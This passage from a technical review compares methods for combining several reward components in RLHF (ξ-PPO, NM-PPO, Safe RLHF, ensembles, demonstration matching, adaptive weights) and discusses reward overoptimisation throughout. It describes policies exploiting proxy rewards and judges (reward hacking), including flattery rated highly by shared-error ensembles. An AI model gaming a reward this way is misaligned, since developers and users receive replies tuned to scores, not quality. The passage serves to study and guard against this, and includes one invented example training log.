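In this formula, m₁ and m₂ are the limited multipliers. When both are near 0, the policy mainly moves back towards the reference model, and when both reach 1, closeness to that model has no weight. The team also measured each component from the rewards that replies actually received, because the value functions' predictions were inaccurate early in training and could make a condition look satisfied when it wasn't.

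### Five training methods

The paper compared this approach with four others, all based on PPO.

| Method | What training raises | Condition on METEOR and intent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed weighted sum, with a KL limit | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the two scores to their proxy points | None, but the reward falls as a score moves away from its proxy point |
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | At least the proxy point |
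| All-PPO | Fixed weighted sum, with a KL limit | At most the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Exactly the proxy point |

PPO and All-PPO used a KL penalty whose coefficient grows when the divergence is above 0.5 and shrinks when it is below, so the coefficient behaves much like a Lagrange multiplier.

PPO-SAT needs no multipliers. It subtracts a penalty based on the squared distance between each score and its proxy point:

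reward = −w₁ × (METEOR − 0.23)² − w₂ × (intent − 0.48)²

As written, this formula slightly favours replies with the wrong intent. A single reply scores either 0 or 1 for intent, so its squared distance from the target of 0.48 is 0.23 if the intent is wrong and 0.27 if it is right. The formula applies the target to every reply, whereas the constrained methods apply it only to the average. PPO-SAT is therefore a weak test of whether proxy points can work with fixed weights.

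### Which method did best

ξ-PPO and µ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores over five training runs each, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. The differences were modest. The paper's graph of all five methods covers a range of only about 0.58 to 0.70.

The two reward components mostly behaved as intended. ξ-PPO brought both close to their targets, while All-PPO kept both below those targets. µ-PPO met both minimums, but its intent score kept rising beyond the proxy point, which may explain why it finished slightly behind ξ-PPO.

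All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods. It rewards the policy for raising METEOR and intent but penalises it for raising them too far, so the reward and penalty oppose each other near the limit. In the published example runs, All-PPO's multipliers and component scores oscillated. ξ-PPO's METEOR multiplier also oscillated, but with long stable periods.

These swings are a known weakness of the method. A multiplier keeps growing until its component reaches the target, and by then it may be so large that the component overshoots. The theory guarantees only that the averages of the policies and multipliers over training converge, and only under idealised conditions. The final policy, which the developer keeps, may be far from that average. The problem is worst for targets in the middle of a component's range, where a proxy point is likely to be. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence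 for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this by seeking a convergence guarantee for the final policy.

The team also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, using settings chosen for the original length. A fixed weighting that works well for one length may lead to overoptimisation if training continues. ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO, but in one of its three runs, the METEOR score fell below its target after about twice the original training time, and the evaluation score dropped with it.

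### Did the exact targets matter?

To test the proxy points, the team ran ξ-PPO with both targets lowered by 10% and with both raised by 10%. With lower targets, the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the policy met its targets early and could start moving back towards the reference model. The score then levelled off at a lower value.

Higher targets also made the results worse. They would have been about 0.25 for METEOR and 0.53 for intent, at or above the highest values the policy had reached in the earlier runs. If the policy can't reach its targets, both multipliers rise towards 1 and the weight on closeness falls towards 0, so ξ-PPO keeps raising METEOR and intent with almost no constraint. This matches the team's observation that training ignored the KL divergence and overoptimised the components.

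ξ-PPO also did better with the joint proxy point than with the two separate ones. This is the strongest evidence for searching for a combination of values, and it holds whether or not correlation caused the difference. However, the evaluation score that judged these runs was the same one that had located the joint point. Another measure of quality might have favoured different targets.

### Was it the changing weights?

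Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that the constrained methods did well because they adjusted the weights during training. They point out that fixing the weights at the multipliers' ideal values may not give the same result. This holds for constrained problems in general, but the KL term in ξ-PPO makes a difference.

Once its multipliers stop changing, the Lagrangian is an ordinary weighted sum with a KL penalty of strength 1, which has only one optimal policy. In the ideal case, ξ-PPO therefore ends at a policy that suitable fixed weights would also produce. Its advantage is that it searches for the weights automatically and aims for values a developer has chosen. With changing weights, a real network may follow a different training path and end at a different policy, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect. Doing so would have required running PPO with weights fixed at those ξ-PPO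 settled on.

The KL penalty may also have affected the comparison. The team tuned PPO's weights over ten runs but report only one KL target, 0.5. ξ-PPO had no such target and could move as far from the reference model as the proxy points required. If 0.5 was too tight or too loose, some of ξ-PPO's lead came from a better distance rather than better weights.

### Searching for targets in a single run

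ξ-PPO needs proxy points before it can start, and finding them took ten training runs. At 128,000 steps each, the search and one final run come to about 1.4 million steps. The team therefore developed NM-PPO, which looks for the targets while it trains. It uses the Nelder–Mead algorithm, a method from 1965 for finding the highest or lowest point of a function without knowing its slope.

With two components, the algorithm keeps three pairs of targets, which form a triangle on the map of METEOR and intent. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each pair in turn, and the evaluation score shows how good each pair is. The algorithm then replaces the worst pair with its mirror image on the other side of the remaining two:

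new pair = midpoint of the better pairs + (midpoint − worst pair)

Suppose the worst pair is 0.17 for METEOR and 0.42 for intent, and the other two are (0.20, 0.46) and (0.19, 0.48). The midpoint of the better two is (0.195, 0.47), and reflecting the worst pair through it gives a new pair, (0.22, 0.52). If the new pair does well, the algorithm tries a point further in the same direction. If it does badly, the algorithm shrinks the triangle formed by the three pairs.

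The team started the search triangle near the untrained model's scores, because the algorithm otherwise proposed impossible combinations, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They also limited each pair to an eighth of the total training time, so that the policy wouldn't train for most of the run toward a target it couldn't reach.

NM-PPO performed well in a run of 256,000 steps, less than a fifth of ξ-PPO's total. Some runs found the highest point predicted by the fitted surface, but another stopped at a lower peak. The team cautions that the search could reach only a small region of the map, so the starting triangle may already have contained a fairly good pair of weights. A problem with more components and a wider range of possible values would be a harder test.

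They tried this once by adding BLEU as a third component. They gave PPO 15 tuning runs, but NM-PPO still got a higher evaluation score with a third of the training steps, averaged over three runs. However, BLEU was already one of the six metrics in the evaluation score, and SacreBLEU, another of the six, measures almost the same thing. Unless they changed the evaluation score for this test, both methods were training directly on part of it.

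Every method in the study also needs the evaluation score, whether to choose weights, locate proxy points or guide the search. Getting this score from automatic metrics takes almost no effort. If people had to rate 100 replies for each of the 200 measurements behind the fitted surface, the developer would need 20,000 ratings. Using five measurements per run would reduce this to 5,000, which is more realistic but still a lot of rating for a single pair of components.

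A developer who can get those ratings could more simply save the policy regularly during ordinary PPO training and keep the version with the highest evaluation score. The paper argues that stopping early is a poor solution when components have different proxy points, but it doesn't include this option in its comparison. NM-PPO similarly returns the best pair of targets it has tested instead of the last one.

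### What the replies looked like

No people rated the replies, but the examples printed in the paper show how limited the model was. In one conversation, a patient complains of a sore throat and headache, and the other speaker offers an examination. The patient in the transcript answers, "Ok, go ahead." The model trained with ξ-PPO instead asked about the patient's condition and whether there was a fever, then answered "No" itself. PPO-SAT produced "What is your name? Moth Moth", and All-PPO asked about the most important step of a quest.

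The scores printed beside the examples are hard to interpret. In another conversation, someone is upset at being turned down by a university. ξ-PPO replied "What did you do?", and the paper lists this reply with a METEOR score of 0.23. The reply shares no words with the transcript's "I am really sorry to hear that", so the score may be an average over many replies.

A handful of examples can't show which method writes better dialogue. But even the best-scoring method's replies often missed the point of the conversation, which suggests that readers might not notice a gain of a few hundredths in the evaluation score.

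### A rerun with a larger model and a learned reward

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran ξ-PPO under conditions closer to modern RLHF. Their policy was Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow general instructions. They replaced METEOR and intent with a single learned reward model as the proxy, in sizes from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score.

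They found the proxy point much as Moskovitz and colleagues did. They trained the policy several times with ordinary PPO, noted the value at which the gold score began to fall in each run, and chose the most cautious of these values as the target.

ξ-PPO kept the proxy score near the target, but the gold score continued to change. Dai and colleagues concluded that a proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimisation begins. Many different policies can have the same average proxy score, and some of them write much better replies than others. Holding the proxy score still therefore doesn't hold quality still.

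Another of their results helps explain this. In three ordinary PPO runs, they checked how often the proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two replies was better. It agreed 72% to 76% of the time when the replies used only word choices that were plausible given the proxy's training data, but only 58% to 62% of the time when they contained unfamiliar choices. Replies with unfamiliar choices became more common as training went on, so a proxy score of, say, 3 may mean something different at the end of training than it did when the developer chose the target.

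The rerun also confirmed that the method can be unstable. ξ-PPO had the most erratic reply lengths of the methods Dai and colleagues compared.

These results are evidence against relying on a fixed proxy point, but the rerun was not an exact replication. Dai and colleagues used ξ-PPO as a baseline for their own method, and they changed how it limits the multiplier because their training had fewer steps. They also used only one component, so they couldn't test whether a joint proxy point works better than separate ones, or whether changing multipliers balance several components better than fixed weights. Their gold score came from another model, so this study has no human ratings either.

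There appears to be no published rerun of the full method, with two or more components, on a larger dialogue model. The nearest test of changing multipliers at that scale used school mathematics problems. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and measured the length, format and correctness of their answers. Its constrained method produced more correct answers than GDPO at all three sizes. It also compared applying multipliers to the rewards with applying them to the advantages, and found that training responded quickly to changes in the multipliers on the advantages. Because mathematics problems have definite right answers, these experiments don't show whether a developer can find a stable proxy point for a quality such as helpfulness or warmth.

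## Which training methods keep a combined reward useful?

The log-sigmoid transformation and conditional rewards limit how far one score can make up for another, and ξ-PPO keeps scores near chosen targets. Other methods limit harm, combine several estimates of one quality, match the scores of good example replies, or adjust the weights during training. These methods need different information from the developer, and none can correct a consistently wrong score.

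### Safety as a limit

To prevent helpfulness from offsetting danger, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on harm.

In one study, crowdworkers first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and financial crime, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

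The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a *cost model*, whose score rises with harm. A limit on harm needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack, so the team added a term to the loss for each labelled reply:

extra loss = −log σ(s × cost), where s is 1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one

A harmless reply with a cost of 2 adds 2.13 to the loss, while one with a cost of −2 adds only 0.13. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmless replies below zero and the costs of harmful replies above it.

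Ideally, every reply would have a cost below zero. That is hard to enforce, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A Lagrange multiplier λ sets the weight on cost, and changes as follows:

log(new λ) = log(old λ) + step size × old λ × (average cost − limit)

With λ at 1, a step size of 0.04 and a limit of −3, an average cost of −1 raises λ to 1.08, and an average cost of −5 lowers it to 0.92. The policy update then uses this advantage:

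A = (A(helpfulness) − λ × A(cost)) / (1 + λ)

Cost has half the total weight when the multiplier λ is 1 and three quarters when λ is 3. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with λ.

The team put Alpaca-7B through three rounds of this training, each with new comparisons and new reward and cost models. From the second round, researchers also tried to provoke harmful replies and added the successful prompts to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The model's Elo rating for helpfulness, based on human comparisons, also rose by 364 points, which would be very unlikely if it had learned to refuse everything.

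Those figures reflect the whole process, including the fresh data. To test the multiplier itself, the team trained models on helpfulness minus cost times a fixed weight of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model with the original. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better on the two qualities together.

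This is good evidence that adjusting a weight is easier than guessing it, but weaker evidence that a changing weight can produce replies that no fixed weight can. As with ξ-PPO, the ideal end point is also the best policy for some fixed weight, and a fixed weight between the seven values might have done as well.

A limit on the average also permits some very harmful replies. If 90% of replies have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that address this kind of weakness. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

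Any such guarantee still depends on the cost model. In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 96% of test replies correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the later two. The experiments also covered only single-turn conversations. The helpfulness score has no upper limit, so the policy can still overoptimise it, and only the KL penalty and the new data counteract this.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

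Like ξ-PPO's multipliers, the one in Safe RLHF can keep swinging even if the average policy converges. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* explains the problem with a simple game. In its smallest version, x stands for the policy and y for the multiplier. Both have an ideal value of 0, and each step changes both at once, using their old values:

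new x = x + a·y

new y = y − a·x

Squaring and adding the two lines gives:

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + a²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore moves the pair further from the ideal point. When a is 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, or 64% after 100 steps. The pair circles zero, so positive and negative values largely cancel in the average, even though the latest values keep getting worse.

The proposed correction, called an *optimistic* update, adjusts the multiplier using a prediction of the next violation. If g is the amount by which the policy currently violates the limit, the prediction is 2 × g − (previous g). When the violation has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, the update uses 0.2 instead of 0.5 because the policy is already improving.

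The paper proves that the final policy approaches the best one if training can choose any probabilities for the replies. For a neural network, it proves only that the policy gets within some distance of the best one, where the distance depends on the errors in each update.

It also gives a toy example with two replies. The first scores 1 for helpfulness and −0.7 for safety, and the second scores 0 and 0.3. Average safety must be at least 0, so the policy can give the first reply at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, so it is already the best policy. Optimistic updates settled, but ordinary updates never did. A fixed multiplier of 1 would also have solved this problem, because both replies would then have a combined reward of 0.3 and training would not favor either.

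The researchers then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, applying the correction to the multiplier. The resulting model scored higher on helpfulness and safety than one trained the ordinary way. But they had chosen large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable, including 0.5 for the multiplier, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the original work. They also evaluated the replies with the same kind of proxy scores that had guided training. The result supports the claim about stability, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the replies or that the correction matters with smaller steps.

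### Several models of one quality

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that all estimate the same quality, whereas the components of a combined reward estimate different qualities. A reply can correctly score high for helpfulness and low for safety, but if two helpfulness models disagree about it, at least one of them must be wrong. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore a sign that the reward for that reply may be unreliable.

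Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine k such models:

mean = (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k

worst case = the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ

uncertainty-penalised score = mean − c × variance of r₁, …, rₖ

Here is how the three rules would treat two replies, with c at 0.5:

| Reply | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Penalised |
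|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
| B | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 8.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.18 |

One model greatly overrates B. The mean lets that mistake decide the ranking, and the other two rules don't.

Like Gao and colleagues, the team used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the team reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

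With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 replies, the worst-case and penalised scores showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited improvement considerably.

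With a combined reward, a developer would apply one of these rules to the models within each component, then add the weighted results. Taking the lowest score across helpfulness and safety would be a different rule, since the reward would depend only on the lower of the two scores. Doubling a component's scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance penalty for a given c, so components on different scales need separate values of c.

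### When every member makes the same mistake

Ensembles offer little protection against errors that their members share. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part of its own, then:

variance of the ensemble's error = shared variance + own variance / k

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors specific to each model, but not the errors they share. If the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5, the total error variance is 1 for a single model, 0.6 for the average of five and 0.505 for the average of a hundred. Disagreement between models also comes only from their individual errors, so if all five models overrate flattery equally, rules that take the lowest score or penalise disagreement overrate it too.

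Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models generalised better than single models, and worked best when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of differing only in the final training stage. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members had similar error patterns. The five models that Coste's team combined shared both their pretraining and their preference data, so they were especially likely to share mistakes.

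According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble average out to zero, the shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of models n grows. If the models share a bias, enlarging the ensemble brings the result closer to the policy that training on the biased average would produce. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly distinguishes error that shifts the ensemble's mean, which a search for high scores can exploit, from error that makes judges disagree and cancels in the average.

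In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged each solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, which gave a smoother reward than a single judge did. Accuracy improved at first but later fell while the combined reward kept rising. Dialogue has no answer key, so the same failure would be harder to notice.

Running five reward models takes more compute than running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, including one shared network with several output layers, small add-on modules for a common model, and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. However, the more the reward models share, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

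### Aiming for the scores of good examples

Instead of pushing a reward as high as possible, training can aim for the score that a good example gets. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave each reply this reward:

reward = −(score of the reply − score of the demonstration)²

If the demonstration scores 4, a reply that scores 4 gets the maximum reward of 0, and replies that score 3 and 5 both get −1, so the policy gains nothing by raising the score above 4. This method gives each prompt its own target. ξ-PPO also uses targets, but it uses one average for the whole dataset and needs an evaluation score to find it.

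To combine several components, the team calculated this reward for each one, normalised the results and added them. They tested this method on summaries of Reddit posts, not dialogue. The demonstrations were summaries that annotators had preferred, and a learned reward model supplied the preference score.

| Training | Preference score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40.2 |
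| Match the preference score | 4.17 | 138 |
| Weighted sum of preference and brevity, with a tuned weight | 4.68 | 50.2 |
| Match both preference and length | 4.23 | 39.4 |

The method's main weakness is that matching a score controls only what that score measures. In the second row, the policy matched the preference score almost perfectly, but its summaries were more than three times too long. When the team added length as a second reward, the policy came close to both targets without a search for weights.

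The tuned weighted sum did about as well as the other method. A judge model rated the summaries for success, factuality, naturalness and verbosity, and both methods ended equally close to the demonstrations, so the other method's advantage was convenience. If a reply can match every target, it earns the maximum reward under any positive weights. The weights affect which reply is best only when the targets conflict.

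The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it penalises replies that are truly better than the demonstration. Rita and colleagues also caution that it reproduces biases in the demonstrations. In their test, the demonstrations' average scores happened to lie on the best trade-off curve the policy could reach. Poorer demonstrations would have set a worse target than necessary on both scores.

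### Moving weight to weaker skills

Adaptive methods change the weights according to how training is going. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, used one to train chatbots to imitate particular characters in private Chinese text messages. A judge model scores ten skills. Five apply to each message, such as brevity, and five apply to the whole conversation, such as consistency with earlier facts. Each skill's weight within its group is proportional to:

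fixed weight × (1.2 − ability) × match

Ability is a running estimate of the policy's average score for a skill, from 0 to 1. Each update moves it at most 31% of the way to the latest average, which smooths out random changes. A skill with an ability of 0.55 gets 2.6 times the multiplier of one with an ability of 0.95. However, the adaptive weights determine only 30% of the reward, and fixed weights determine the rest. If these two skills were equally important and had equal match factors, the weaker one would get 57% of the total weight.

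The match factor is largest when a reply's score is close to the estimated ability, and is meant to focus training on what the policy can learn next. It has an odd side effect. Suppose the ability is 0.6 for two equally important skills, the match factor has a width of 0.2, and a reply scores 0.6 on the first skill. If it scores 0.3 on the second, its adaptive reward is 0.53. If it scores 0, its adaptive reward rises to 0.59, because the match factor nearly removes the failed skill from the average. The fixed part of the reward corrects the order here, giving totals of 0.47 and 0.39. (This leaves out a small bonus for passing every check.)

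In one of the few tests of adaptive weights on real dialogue, the share of conversations that passed every check rose after reinforcement learning from 19% to 39% for a 27B model and from 13% to 18% for a 9B model. However, the test compared the trained models with their earlier versions, not with models trained on fixed weights. The benchmark also used the same judging procedure as the reward, so its results can't be used to tell whether the models learned to exploit the judge.

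The individual scores are mixed evidence that the weighting rule helps weak skills. The 9B model was weakest at staying consistent with earlier facts, and that score rose only from 0.696 to 0.708. Its average score for whole conversations fell slightly. One likely reason is that the rule moves weight only within each group, while the conversation group's share stays fixed at 30%. The 27B model improved on its weakest skills, but its score for taking the initiative fell from 0.992 to 0.970.

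### Other rules for changing weights

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward component in proportion to the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean. If correctness has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and format has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.49, format gets 96% of the weight. The rationale is that a component whose scores have become nearly identical provides little further training signal.

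The gains were small. Adding the rule to GDPO raised accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark from 33.8% to 34.0% for a 1.5B model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a 3B model. On Reddit summaries, the total score rose from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20, as scored by the same judge that supplied the reward. The rule added less than 3% to the time per training step. All the tests used two rewards.

Learned reward models add a difficulty because their scores have no natural zero. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, shifting their mean to 2 makes the ratio of standard deviation to mean 0.5, while shifting it to 10 makes the ratio 0.1. This arbitrary choice of zero changes the weight fivefold. He et al. acknowledge that their measure depends on such shifts.

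Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two rules in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. The first tests the policy on validation problems after every step. It measures how much the new scores extend the range of trade-offs achieved so far, then multiplies the next step's rewards by a factor that grows with this gain. If the best earlier result is 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, a result of 0.7 on both extends the covered area by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the factor is 0.71. With no gain, the factor is 0.5.

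This factor leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged, and GRPO's normalisation should cancel it. The mathematics results are consistent with this. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 under one set of weights and fell from 0.832 to 0.825 under another, so these differences may be due to chance. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, two of three settings improved accuracy, length and clarity together.

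The second rule gives more weight to components whose updates agree with the overall direction of training. It lengthened each training step by 159% to 189% in the *SAW* experiments. It could also be risky for safety, because if a safety component conflicts with all the others, its updates will disagree with the overall direction, and the rule may reduce its weight just when it is needed.

### Could adaptive weights favour the least reliable score?

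Adaptive rules use the average or spread of a component's scores to estimate how much the policy still has to learn, but faulty scoring can produce the same values. If a judge gives even excellent replies 0.5 for warmth, a rule that favours weak skills will keep adding weight to warmth, and training will increasingly optimise the policy for that judge's faulty scores.

A rule that gives more weight to components with more spread can similarly overweight a noisy one. Suppose real differences in quality have a standard deviation of 0.1 and independent scoring noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The measured standard deviation is √(0.01 + 0.09), or about 0.32. At the same mean, this component gets more than three times the weight it would get without the noise, although noise makes up 90% of its variance. A Lagrange multiplier can also grow too large when a cost model wrongly flags harmless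 replies, because it keeps rising if the policy can't meet the limit.

Not every error does more damage under adaptive weights. In the earlier mathematics test that set random length rewards to zero, discounting nearly perfect components reduced the loss of accuracy. Consistent errors in a learned judge are more worrying, because the policy can learn to exploit them. A direct test would give one judge a consistent error and track both its weight and people's ratings of the replies. Until that is tested, it seems sensible to cap how far a weight can rise, and to check a component against human judgements of recent replies before raising its weight.

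### What each method needs

| Method | Required information | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on harm (Dai and colleagues) | Harm labels and rankings, and a limit | Harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds | A safe average can include dangerous replies |
| Optimistic multiplier updates | As above | Stable toy example, and higher proxy scores for a 7B model with large steps | Stable training on a wrong score |
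| Ensemble (Coste and colleagues) | Several reward models for each quality | Less overoptimisation, as judged by a larger reward model | Members share errors |
| Matching demonstrations (Rita and colleagues) | A good example for every prompt | Matched a tuned weighted sum on summaries | Penalises replies better than the example |
| More weight on weak skills (Song and colleagues) | Scores with a known range for every skill | More dialogues passed every check, with the same judge as in training | Can favour a skill that the judge underrates |
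| More weight on varied scores (He and colleagues) | Mean and spread of each score | Small gains in tool use and summarising | Noise can raise a weight |

Several of these methods can work together. For example, a developer could use an ensemble as the cost model in Safe RLHF and assign higher costs to replies on which its members disagree. This would reduce the effect of one member's scoring errors while still limiting the average cost, but errors shared by the whole ensemble would remain.

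### Checks during training

A combined reward can rise while one of its components gets worse, so developers should log every component separately. The log should contain each component's raw scores, their spread within a prompt, and the component's current weight. Raw scores are needed because normalised scores average zero by design. On the tool-calling task in *SAW*, for example, the total alone would not have shown that correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while format stayed near zero at first and improved mainly afterwards.

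This invented training log is for a combined reward with three equally weighted components. The last column is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained model to the starting model.

| Step | Helpfulness | Safety | Brevity | Combined reward | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 1.91 | 61% |
| 400 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.22 | 64% |
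| 600 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 2.35 | 55% |

The last version had the highest combined reward, but people liked the version from step 400 best. Judging by the component scores, this mismatch probably arose because higher scores for brevity made up for lower scores for helpfulness after step 400.

The last column is useful only because it isn't part of the reward. A second reward model, like the one Bai and colleagues used, is a cheaper check. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training against one reward model may not improve the score from another model trained on the same data, so this check can detect a policy that exploits one model's quirks. To find errors both models share, a developer needs human ratings or tests for a specific fault, such as sycophancy. Growing disagreement within an ensemble is also a reason to look more closely, though models that agree can still all be wrong.

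To decide when to stop training, a developer can take the saved versions of the model that meet a minimum safety score and keep the one that scores best on a measure outside the combined reward.

The outside measure has to be precise enough to tell the candidates apart. If each percentage in the example came from 200 comparisons on separate prompts, the difference between 64% and 55% would have a standard error of about 5 points. Even that 9-point drop could be due to chance, and the earlier 3-point gain would be very weak evidence of improvement. With 800 comparisons per version, the standard error would be about 2.4 points.

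Choosing among many saved versions also makes the outside measure somewhat less reliable, since the top-scoring version may lead partly by luck. Using validation scores to change the rewards during training, as Lu and colleagues did, makes those scores part of the training signal. A developer should therefore reserve a final set of prompts and human ratings for testing only the chosen version, and should expect it to score somewhat lower there.
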